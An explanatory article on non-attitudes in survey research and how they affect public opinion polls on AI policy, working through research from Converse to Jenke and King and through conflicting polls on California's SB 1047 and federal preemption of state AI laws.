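# Non-attitudes in public opinion polls on AI policy

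## What non-attitudes are and why researchers disagree about them

A non-attitude is an answer to a survey question from someone who has no real opinion on the matter. The American political scientist Philip Converse made the idea central to opinion research in 1964, and survey researchers have argued ever since about how common such answers are. The argument matters for AI policy because pollsters now ask the public about rules that few people have encountered before. These pollsters include the commercial firm YouGov, the Pew Research Center and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

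Suppose a poll asks a typical question about AI policy: "Should the federal government require an independent audit of any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations before its developer can release it?" The question is a forced choice, meaning that respondents can answer only "support" or "oppose", with no "don't know" option. Suppose 70% choose "support". Some of them may have followed the debate over such thresholds and reached a view. Others may never have heard of a training threshold but distrust technology companies and like the idea of a check on them. A few will have chosen the first answer just to move on to the next question. The topline, the overall percentage for each answer, is 70% regardless of how many supporters are in each group.

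### Converse's panel

Converse's evidence came from a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once. The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed a national sample in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and repeated a set of policy statements, such as that government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Converse (1964) reported in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* that about thirteen people in twenty took the same side on a typical statement in successive interviews, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the research up to then, Smith (1981) puts the correlations between interviews at .3 to .5, where 1 would mean that everybody kept exactly the same position.

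Real changes of opinion probably don't explain why people's answers changed. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did, but if opinions had been drifting, predictions over four years should have been worse than predictions over two. The overall percentages also barely moved, so almost as many people would have had to change their minds in one direction as in the other.

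Converse proposed instead that the public divides into two groups on a given issue. Some people hold a fixed opinion and give it every time, and the rest answer at random. Three interviews with the same people can test this "black and white" model. If the model is right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so the correlation between switchers' 1958 and 1960 answers should be zero. The people who didn't switch include both real opinion-holders and random answerers who happened to give the same answer twice, so their correlation should be below 1 by an amount the model predicts. On the power-and-housing question, the correlation for the whole sample was .24, which implied .00 for the switchers and .47 for everyone else. Converse found .004 and .49.

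The fit is startling, but Converse had picked that question because it seemed the most likely to fit. It was abstract, remote from most people's lives and undisturbed by events. The other questions fitted less well, and he attributed the gap to a small group who really had changed their minds. When he excluded everyone who switched sides or admitted to having no opinion, the people left were not a clear majority of the electorate on any of eight issues, and on power and housing they were less than 20%. An audit threshold for AI models looks more like the power and housing question than like school desegregation, where answers were much steadier.

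### How people produce an answer

Coin-tossing describes the pattern of answers but doesn't explain how people answer when they have no opinion ready. The psychologist Jon Krosnick explains this as satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out the best one. According to Krosnick (1999), *Survey Research*, answering carefully takes four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgement, and matches the judgement to one of the options. Weak satisficers do all four steps carelessly, for example by taking the first option that seems reasonable. Strong satisficers skip the memory search and the judgement. They look for hints in the wording to find an answer that seems acceptable, and if there are none they pick one arbitrarily.

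Respondents are more likely to satisfice when a question is harder and when they have less ability or motivation to answer it. Ability includes practice in thinking about the topic and having already formed a judgement. A low-information respondent is someone who knows little about the subject of the question, whatever their education, so a surgeon can be one when the question is about training thresholds. Most people find the audit question hard, have had little practice thinking about its topic, and don't consider it very important to them personally.

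Krosnick's theory differs from Converse's model in how it expects careless answers to be distributed. Converse's model treats them as coin tosses, which split evenly, whereas Krosnick's satisficers share habits that can tilt the result to one side. Many people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Krosnick reports that, over ten studies, an average of 52% agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. People who read a list of options favour the early ones, and people who hear it read out mostly favour the late ones. The theory therefore predicts that the majority view on an unfamiliar policy can change with the question's wording and layout. Polls on SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, give a concrete example of this concern. Not all the evidence supports the theory, however. Krosnick's own work with Howard Schuman found that order effects were no stronger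 among people who were less sure of their opinions or cared less about the issue.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman explain survey answers in terms of considerations, the separate thoughts for and against a policy that a person may call to mind when asked about it. They assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues and answer by averaging whichever ones are in mind at that moment. They also assume that which ones come to mind is a matter of chance, with recent thoughts more likely to do so. In May 1987, one teacher told interviewers that government should spend more because the country faced a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools.

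The teacher was taking part in a pilot study that had people talk about policy questions as well as answer them. When interviewers made respondents stop and think before answering, about three quarters showed some conflict on each of three issues. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that the researchers had been unsure how much people could say. Almost everyone offered at least one relevant comment, and the average was about four per issue.

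That is hard to reconcile with the idea that much of the public has no thoughts on policy issues, but the issues were job guarantees, aid to black Americans and the level of government services, all long familiar. Under the model, people asked about something they rarely think about answer from the single consideration that comes to mind. For the audit question, it might be last week's news story about a chatbot or the reassuring sound of "independent audit". Such an answer provides information about how people feel towards technology companies or regulators, but almost none about their views on the threshold.

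The answer is a non-attitude by the definition, because the respondent held no opinion on the audit rule. Smith complained that Converse's label covered both people who had no idea what a question was about and people who understood it and formed a sincere view on the spot. He thought attitudes and non-attitudes lay on a continuum.

Zaller has since warned that polls can miss opinions. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would turn against him if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time did not show that voters felt so strongly, but in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) thinks it quite possible that Kennedy was right. By the same reasoning, people with no view on audit thresholds might still punish a government that let an AI disaster happen.

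### Vague questions or vague minds

Other researchers think the questions are mostly at fault. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen reanalysed Converse's panel and argued that people's underlying attitudes were very stable, but that vague wording made it hard for them to report the same attitude the same way twice. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad topic. Errors in single questions tend to cancel out in an average, and the averages were much steadier over time than the single answers.

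Converse had anticipated part of this. He picked out people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews and found that their answers to the standard question on it were much steadier, and began to approach the stability of party loyalty. This meant the same wording worked well enough for people who cared about the issue. Averaging also has a weakness, because it cancels random variation from any source, including variation in the respondent's mind. It recovers a general leaning, so stable support for regulating AI, averaged over twenty questions, would not show that anyone had a view on the audit rule.

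One way to test whether poll questions are at fault for unstable answers is to compare people who know a lot about politics with people who know little. If they are, both groups' answers should be equally unstable. For decades, this comparison gave mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) argue in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that researchers had been measuring the wrong kind of knowledge. Their own measure was whether people could say which party or candidate stood to the left of the other on the issue.

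Their clearest example is a panel of Americans interviewed in 1972 and 1976 about four economic policies. The correlation between the two interviews varied little with general political knowledge, from .57 in the least informed fifth to .67 in the most informed. But it was .88 among people who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four policies in both years and .36 among those who got none right, even though the researchers had already averaged over the four questions to reduce measurement error. Only 8% of the panel were in the top group, and 35% were in the bottom one. The pattern also held within individuals, who were steadier on the issues where they knew the parties' positions. Age, general attentiveness and other fixed traits cannot explain that.

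Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20–40% of US citizens hold stable views on many policy issues, and that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves. On "easy" issues such as abortion, however, even people who cannot say where the parties stand have moderately stable views. The researchers leave open whether people copy their party's line or learn it because they already care. Their surveys come from periods when the parties took clearly different positions. Where the parties have taken no clear position on a technical AI rule, voters have no party line to learn, and one of the main anchors of stable opinion is missing.

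In the newest study, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject both sides. They asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Almost nothing can change in those few minutes, and their checks suggest that respondents do not notice the repetition. Response instability, the share of people who answer an identical question differently when nothing relevant has changed, averaged 23.0% across 53 surveys. In four experiments that compared older questions from a national election study with better-worded versions, instability did not change significantly.

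They attribute much of the remainder to randomness in human choice. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice for them and the country, then asked them to vote in four separate contests. Someone who wanted the best result would choose A every time, but 45% mixed their votes. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half did so. This is good evidence that people do not turn beliefs into choices mechanically, but weaker evidence about policy questions, since people may spread their votes when they see four similar contests in a row.

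Jenke and King grant that everybody lacks preferences on some subjects. They reject only the claim that missing preferences explain instability on major issues, the kind that presidential campaigns debate. A computing threshold is not one of those issues, and some of their results suggest that answers about it would be less stable than average. Instability rose steeply with the complexity of the question, from almost nothing when people gave their gender to 53% for a long question about environmental regulation, although that question had a seven-point scale, which left more room for answers to change. When people had only two seconds to answer a standard two-option question, instability was about 50%, the rate expected from random answers.

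### What a 23% rate can mean

Suppose a person answers "support" with probability p each time they are asked the audit question, regardless of their earlier answers. The chance of "support" and then "oppose" is p(1−p), and the reverse order is equally likely, so the chance of a changed answer is 2p(1−p). That chance is one half for someone who answers by tossing a coin (p = 0.5) and zero for someone with a fixed view (p = 0 or 1).

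If 23% of people change sides when asked again, it could be that 46% answer at random and the rest never change, since half of 46 is 23. The figure fits equally well if everyone leans one way and gives their usual answer about 87% of the time, since 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 is about 0.23. Converse described the first kind of public, and Jenke and King describe something close to the second. Converse's figure of 35% changing sides would fit a public in which 70% answer at random, or one in which everyone gives their usual answer 77% of the time.

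| | 46% toss coins, 54% never change | Everyone gives their usual answer 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Change between two interviews | 23% | 23% |
| Switchers who switch again at a third interview | 50% | 50% |
| Non-switchers who switch at a third interview | 15% | 15% |
| Switch every time over four interviews | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| Meaning of a 70% topline for "support" | 47% firm support, 7% firm opposition, 46% no opinion | 77% lean towards support, 23% lean against |

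A third interview does not help distinguish the two publics, which somewhat weakens Converse's famous test. When a question has two possible answers, both publics would produce a zero correlation among people who switch answers. Converse's questions allowed degrees of agreement, so the two would not produce exactly the same results there. But he conceded in a note that a rival description could fit even the power-and-housing answers, and he dismissed it as absurd, which is a judgement of plausibility. Four interviews can separate the two publics, and Freeder and colleagues cite analyses of four-interview panels by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi that favour Converse's and Zaller's accounts over measurement error. AI policy polls usually interview each person once, so they cannot make this distinction.

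Stable answers can also be non-attitudes. If people with no opinion on AI audits say "support" 80% of the time because the proposal sounds responsible, only 32% of them will change their answer when asked again. If they say "support" every time, none will.

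## Checking how many respondents had an opinion

Most AI policy polls interview each person only once, so a reader can't detect non-attitudes by checking whether answers change. The reader can instead check the topline for a no-opinion option ("don't know" or "not sure"), a question about how much respondents had heard or knew about the topic, and a question about how sure they were of their answers. Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, complained that most policy polls used forced-choice questions and did not measure how strongly people felt.

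Charts and press releases often leave these details out. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults about AI in February 2026. One chart from the survey, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), covers only people with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew notes under the chart that it omitted people who did not answer or gave other responses. Readers have to open the topline to find out how many were unsure.

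### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local people about an invented "Public Affairs Act". Smith reports that 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, on agricultural trade and monetary control, and 26–31% offered opinions. Sturgis and Smith (2010) report in *Fictitious issues revisited* that the share fell to about one in ten in both projects when interviewers first gave people a chance to say they had no opinion. A no-opinion option removes most of these answers, but some people will still judge a law they cannot know anything about.

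Sturgis and Smith asked people in Britain about two fictitious bills, and 15% took a side on a Monetary Control Bill and 11% on an Agricultural Trade Bill. The question had no explicit "don't know" option, but about a fifth to a quarter of people chose "neither support nor oppose". The researchers suspect that many of them did so to avoid admitting ignorance. People may choose a middle answer in an AI poll for the same reason.

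Some of the answers were not random. Supporters of the British monetary bill outnumbered opponents by two to one. Smith explains that many people in the American study supported the Monetary Control Act because they assumed it was meant to curb inflation, though it actually dealt with bank regulation. Respondents can also take cues from party names. YouGov reused the Public Affairs Act in a British poll, and Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 18% gave an opinion. Labour voters split 12% to 11% on repealing it. In a separate group who were told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, Labour voters opposed it by 24% to 10%. These subsamples were small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

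Sturgis and Smith found that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the two fictitious bills. People who did well on a short political knowledge quiz were less likely to, although the evidence for this was clear for only one of the bills. Restricting an AI poll to politically interested voters would therefore not remove the problem of non-attitudes, and might make it worse.

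### Whether to offer "don't know"

Offering a "don't know" option typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20–25 percentage points, Smith reports, but many of the people who choose it do have thoughts on the issue. In one national survey on wind energy, interviewers classified 45% of the "don't knows" as ambivalent, meaning they could not decide between the answers. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) studied face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990 and concluded that the option encouraged satisficing and shrank the sample without making the remaining answers better. Many survey organisations took their advice and stopped offering it.

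Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested whether that advice holds for online polls. In a split-sample experiment, they asked 4,810 Americans about eight issues and showed a "don't know" option to a random half. Everyone could skip questions, but the half without the option did so only 10 times out of 19,240 (0.05%). In the other half, 15% of responses were "don't know" or a skip. The share of "don't knows" ranged from about 6% on the easiest issues to 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax. A pollster's statement that respondents were free to skip is therefore almost no evidence of how many had an opinion.

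Average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8% when the option was there. Most of that drop comes from people choosing the option instead of taking a side. If 15% of people choose it, and they would otherwise have split like everyone else, support falls from 67.3% to about 57%. Among people who did give an opinion, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one point on average, too little to rule out chance. The largest shift on any issue was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates. This supports Krosnick's side of the argument, since a pollster who only wants to know which side is ahead can usually manage without the option.

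Offering a "don't know" option can change the results among low-information respondents, whom Elkjær and Wlezien defined as people who got at most one of five political knowledge questions right. When forced to choose, this group split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. When they could answer "don't know", only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it, about 10 points fewer. Their answers also moved away from an even split by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, while well-informed people's answers hardly changed. On three of the eight issues, however, the low-information group did not move in the expected direction.

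One respondent answered "don't know" to a question about the estate tax, was later asked it again without that option, and wrote to the researchers to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that, of the people who would have said "don't know" if they could, 37% answered at random when they couldn't, and the rest had a preference. The share answering at random was 73% among low-information respondents and 4% among the best informed. These estimates count only guesses that split evenly between the answers. Someone with no opinion who picks the more agreeable answer would be counted as having a preference, so the true share of non-attitudes could be higher.

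Offering a "don't know" option matters a good deal for a claim that "most Americans support" an AI rule. On the estate tax, a majority of respondents who had to pick a side favoured repeal, but "don't know" was the most common answer among those offered it. An audit threshold for AI models seems closer to the estate tax than to the minimum wage, on which only 6% said "don't know".

### What guessing does to a topline

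Suppose 70% of a sample have an opinion on the audit rule and split 70–30 in favour. Then 49% of the whole sample are real supporters and 21% are real opponents. The other 30% have no opinion, and the topline depends on how they respond.

| What the 30% with no opinion do | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "don't know" | 49% | 21% |
| Guess evenly | 64% | 36% |
| Guess 80–20 for "support" | 73% | 27% |
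| Guess 80–20 for "oppose" | 55% | 45% |

Every forced-choice version shows a majority in favour, though fewer than half of the people hold that view. When people with no opinion guess evenly between the two answers, they pull the result towards 50–50. If the wording tilts their guesses, the result can move in either direction. The 18-point difference between 73% and 55% comes entirely from people with no opinion.

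A reader usually has to work backwards from the published result to estimate support among people with an opinion. If T is the published support, g the share of respondents who guessed and s the share of guessers who picked "support", then support among people with an opinion is (T − gs)/(1 − g). If published support is 64% and 30% of respondents guessed, the result is 70% if the guesses split evenly, 57% if 80% of guessers picked "support", and 83% if 20% did. The published margin of error, such as the ±2% attached to the forced-choice question in TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), covers only random variation in who ends up in the sample.

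### How many people are unsure about AI

A "not sure" share of 30% is realistic for some AI questions. In November 2025, YouGov asked 14,928 US adults about preemption, in which a federal law blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. The question, published as *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), gave no arguments for either side, and about 30% of respondents appear to have chosen "not sure".

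General questions often draw fewer "don't know" answers. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% were not sure about the pace of AI, while 63% thought it was too fast. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June whether the US or China was more advanced in developing AI, 33% were not sure. But that was a factual question, and Smith notes that people say "don't know" much more readily to factual questions than to opinion questions.

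The pattern is unreliable. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked people how optimistic or pessimistic they were about AI's long-term impact on society. The question requires no technical knowledge, but 29% were not sure. Some of them may well have had many thoughts about AI and been unable to combine them into an overall judgment.

Comparisons between pollsters also mix differences in subject with differences in question format. Two other polls covered preemption shortly before or after YouGov's plain question on it. A YouGov poll for a think tank asked about putting preemption into a defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* reports 57% opposed and 19% in favour, which leaves about 24% on neither side. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) described a bill in Congress and asked which of two views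 came closer to the respondent's own, and only about 12% seem to have answered "not sure". The share of Americans without an opinion on preemption is unlikely to have fallen from 30% to 12% within weeks. Some questions probably gave people more to react to.

Question format can also matter within a single survey. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) recorded 17% "not sure" on a question with answers ranging from "very positive" to "very negative", but 1% when it asked whether government had done too little or too much to regulate AI. It is hard to believe that 99% of Americans had a considered view on how much the government regulates AI. Readers who see a figure that low should check whether respondents could see the "not sure" option or had to volunteer it.

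A European survey allows a cleaner comparison because it put several AI questions to the same people. *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance* (Binst, Bircan and Smets, 2025) analysed 27,382 people's answers from 2019. When asked whether a digital service should tell them that it uses AI, 7.0% said "don't know", compared with 11.9% on the more abstract question of how to make sure that AI develops ethically. The difference is modest but in the direction that Converse's work would suggest.

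Binst and colleagues also found that "don't know" was more common among women, older people, people with less education and people in lower-status jobs. With other characteristics held equal, their model predicts that 1.6% of professionals would give no opinion on the ethics question, against 6.9% of farmers and fishermen. Part of the gap was associated with how people saw themselves, including whether they felt that they understood what was going on in the world and that their voice counted. Some people who have an opinion may therefore say "don't know" because they doubt that anyone wants to hear it.

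This makes it risky to drop the "don't knows" and recalculate the percentages, since the people left differ from the public as a whole. Binst and colleagues cite a study of attitudes to AI by Vu and Lim in which removing people with missing answers cut the sample from 27,901 to 16,672. It is safer to report support as a share of all respondents and give the "don't know" figure beside it.

### Hearing of AI and knowing about a bill

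Almost everyone has now heard of AI, so a question about awareness of AI does little to separate people who know about a policy from people who don't. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 95% of UK adults had heard of AI and 66% said they could explain it at least partly. Few surveys test such claims. In an older UK survey that asked for a definition, 42% of people gave a plausible one and a quarter thought AI meant robots. In the US in 2018, only 28% correctly identified Netflix or Amazon recommendations as a use of AI. These tests predate ChatGPT, and people would probably do better today. But people who use chatbots daily may still not know that Congress is considering preemption.

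Asking people how much they have heard about the particular bill is more useful, and testing whether they know a fact about it is better still. Smith describes a Gallup poll from the 1970s in which 96% of people had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget. A quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time, and only 3% knew that it was in deficit and roughly by how much.

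However, people can hold real opinions without knowing the relevant facts. As Smith points out, a free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage without knowing the current one. Similarly, someone may sincerely want audits of AI companies but have no view on the computing threshold, and a pollster who asks about both in one question cannot tell which one people support.

People also have different things in mind when they read the word "AI". In October 2025, the survey firm Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*). An AI interviewer then asked what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others had thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or medical tools. Among people who mentioned only effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits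 were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who mentioned effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. The study doesn't establish that, because the interviewer asked for reasons only after people had answered, and somebody who already dislikes AI may cite job losses to justify the dislike. But it does give good reason to doubt that a general question about "AI" measures a view on any particular rule, since both groups had opinions, but about different things.

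### How sure people are

A follow-up such as "How sure are you about that answer?" can catch people whom a no-opinion option misses, but people tend to overstate how sure they are. Across the eight issues in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, 91% said they were fairly or extremely sure. Even on the estate tax, the half who weren't offered "don't know" averaged 3.0 on a four-point scale, or "fairly sure", although well over a third of them would probably have chosen "don't know" if they could. The average was 3.39 among people who were offered "don't know" but gave an opinion. In an AI poll, "fairly sure" is therefore weak evidence of a real opinion, and the share who are "extremely sure" deserves more attention.

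Moore prefers to ask how upset people would be if the decision went against them. He tried this in a 2011 poll on new bicycle lanes in New York City and counted anyone who would not be upset as having no opinion. By that count, most of the public was unengaged, and supporters and opponents were roughly equal in number. Marist and Quinnipiac ran forced-choice polls at about the same time and found New Yorkers heavily in favour, with only 6–7% having no opinion. Moore's rule is probably too strict, since a person can have a steady preference about bicycle lanes, or AI audits, and not be upset when the decision goes the other way. But his question would identify people who chose "support" for an AI bill and would hardly mind if it failed.

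## Checking how far the wording made the result

People who know little about a policy have to judge it by what the pollster tells them. This makes their answers sensitive to framing, the choice of descriptions, arguments and facts in the question. Opposing groups have published conflicting poll results on two AI policies, a California safety bill in 2024 and preemption in 2025.

### California's SB 1047

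SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let California's attorney general sue over some failures. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The bill's supporters polled first. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) in May. Binder told respondents that the bill would require companies to test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" against disasters such as a power grid shutdown. The description included no argument against the bill.

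The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024) told respondents that the bill's supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that its opponents feared "red tape" and harm to small developers. The Institute favours regulation. It states its aim to "both gauge and shape public opinion" in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, which reports a second poll from early August.

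The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll that found more opposition than support. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, told people that "small startup companies" could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive jobs out of California. In the previous question, the firm had told them that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state within five years.

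The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill's language on penalties. Wiener's objection was stronger, because a company that spends over $100 million training one model is hardly a small startup.

In September, the Institute wrote a poll jointly with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who had criticised the bill. The agreed wording, given in AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, then gave each side's case. The opponents' case was now that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies.

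| Poll in 2024 | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | 59% | 20% | 22% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | 65% | 25% | about 10% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 28% | 46% | 26% neutral |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | 62% | 25% | about 13% |

Suppose the July poll and Bold Decision's August poll represented the same voters. Then 59% of them would support the bill on the July wording and 28% on Bold Decision's. Even if everyone in the 28% was also in the 59%, the other 31% of voters in the 59% would support the bill only on the July wording. The share whose support depends on the wording could be higher, because some people might support the bill only on Bold Decision's wording.

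The published margins of error were ±5.2 and ±3.1 points, which give the gap a margin of about ±6 points (√(5.2² + 3.1²)). Allowing for sampling error alone, the gap could be anywhere from 25 to 37 points. Ordinary response instability wouldn't produce a gap like this, because random changes of answer mostly cancel out in the total.

Many of these 31% may have gone from support to "neutral" rather than to opposition. Opposition was 26 points higher in Bold Decision's poll, but the 22% who were unsure in July could account for most of that difference. Only about 4% of voters would then need to have moved from support to opposition, which is within sampling error.

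The polls also differed in date, panel and population, but these differences probably explain less than half of the gap. In September, YouGov repeated Binder's description almost word for word in the *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) for Economic Security Project Action, whose Californian arm was another of the bill's co-sponsors. Support was 78%, against 77% in Binder's poll, even though a different pollster had surveyed the whole country four months later. The Institute's own results varied more. They rose from 59% in July to 70% in a third poll in late August, as The American Prospect reported, so a difference of about ten points between two polls may have little to do with wording.

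### What the joint poll settled

The joint poll is good evidence that support did not depend on hiding the opponents' case. A critic helped write the question, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. The 28% in Bold Decision's poll therefore looks like a reaction to its description of the bill.

The joint poll did not settle how firm the support was. When the pollsters gave further arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they listed well-known people and groups on each side, the split narrowed to 48% and 33%. Most of the narrowing came from Democrats, among whom the supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 18, compared with 11 to 9 among Republicans. The listed opponents included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, both prominent Democrats, so people may have been following party cues. But the question that listed the names also contained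 new arguments, which may explain part of the change.

The July poll contains clearer signs of soft opinion. In it, 59% of respondents supported the bill, but only 52% thought Newsom should sign it and 47% thought their representatives should vote for it. So at least 12% supported the bill without saying their representatives should vote for it. The share who were unsure rose from 22% to 38%. Yet when the Institute asked whether the bill was too aggressive, not aggressive enough or "just right", with no "not sure" option, 60% chose "just right". Some of them probably picked the answer that sounded safest.

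### Could voters judge Anthropic's amendments?

The Institute's early August poll also asked about changes that the AI company Anthropic wanted. In a letter to the legislature, Anthropic (2024) proposed that the state could act before any harm had occurred only if a company failed to produce, publish or follow a safety plan, made false statements about the plan, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the company had taken reasonable care.

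The poll turned this into a choice between enforcing safety standards before harm occurs and holding companies liable only afterwards. The first option was chosen by 69% of respondents and the second by 17%. Neither matched Anthropic's proposal, which kept some enforcement before harm. The Institute also found that 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency, while 16% wanted to remove it. In July, 34% had been unsure whether the state should create it.

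Voters can sensibly say whether they want safety rules enforced before an accident, but few could have judged Anthropic's main argument that nobody yet knew which precautions worked and that a new agency might require the wrong ones. Daniel Colson, the Institute's director, nevertheless called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the unamended bill.

Lawmakers later removed the Division and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Support was 65% before the amendments and 62% in the September joint poll, which suggests that voters had no strong attachment to these provisions. This is only weak evidence, because the September question used a different description and did not mention what lawmakers had removed.

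### Preemption in 2025

TechNet, a network of technology executives, wanted a single national AI policy. For TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), the firm Morning Consult gave 2,065 registered voters a forced choice in June between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own". The national policy was chosen by 71%. The question just before this one asked whether a national standard was important so that America could "set standards for the rest of the world".

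Morning Consult then asked a series of mostly one-sided questions. These included warnings that a "fragmented system" of state laws could help China and that 50 sets of laws would burden small companies, although one question included the argument that federal regulation was too slow. When Morning Consult repeated the original choice, 76% picked the national policy. TechNet put this second figure in the headline of its press release, *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025).

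TechNet found almost the same thing in November, when support rose from 71% to 75%. A similar rise in two separate samples is unlikely to be chance. The arguments probably caused it. But the repeated question also began with a reminder that people sometimes change their minds during a survey, which may have encouraged some respondents to change theirs.

On the other policy questions in June that offered a "don't know" option, 14–23% of respondents chose it. If 20% of voters had no view on the national policy and their guesses split evenly between support and opposition, real support would be 61% of the sample and real opposition 19%, so guessing of that kind would not explain the majority.

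Opponents of preemption found majorities on their side. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has repeatedly warned against preemption, commissioned YouGov to ask about blocking states from regulating AI "for ten years". The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports 55% against, 18% in favour and 27% unsure. In November, the institute asked about adding such a block to "a military spending bill", and its *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports 57% against and 19% in favour.

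Both questions gave people an extra reason to object, either the length of the ban or its place in an unrelated bill. YouGov's plain question that November gave neither reason. About 30% were apparently unsure, and neither side had more than 39%, no matter how the other four answers divided between them. YouGov therefore found a three-to-one majority with one question and a fairly even split with another, although the plain question went to all adults and the think tank's polls covered voters.

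Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was leading a coalition against the ten-year ban when it commissioned a poll in May. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting the ban in the budget bill, while 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That statement gives only one side, and Krosnick found that this format favours agreement.

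Agree-or-disagree statements produced large majorities for both campaigns. In the Common Sense poll, 77% agreed that states should have the right to make laws about technology, according to Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*. In TechNet's June poll, 63% agreed that individual states should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country. If the two samples represented the same voters, at least 40% of them would agree with both statements (77 + 63 − 100).

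Demand Progress first asked whether people trusted AI companies and whether large technology companies had too much influence. It then asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows 52% in favour and 35% against. Later in the survey, 53% preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed, while 34% preferred a single national standard that they could not exceed.

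The choice of pollster does not explain the disagreement. Morning Consult, TechNet's pollster, also polled for the Tech Oversight Project, which opposes preemption, in December. Voters in that poll favoured, by two to one, letting states pass their own AI laws, according to the group's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026).

The dispute has continued in 2026 over a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% of likely voters in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed "efforts to weaken" state laws on catastrophic risk. Supporters of the bill would be unlikely to describe it as an effort to weaken those laws.

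### Different questions or missing opinions

The main objection to treating these contradictions as evidence of non-attitudes is that the questions describe different things. Someone could want large AI companies to test their models but not want small startups fined, and so support the bill in the Institute's poll and oppose the one in Bold Decision's. That person would have a firm opinion and have answered both questions honestly.

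The objection is even stronger for preemption. A voter who wants AI regulated might most prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed, then a single national policy, then separate state laws, and lastly no laws at all. She would give the more popular answer in all four of the polls below, including a university survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

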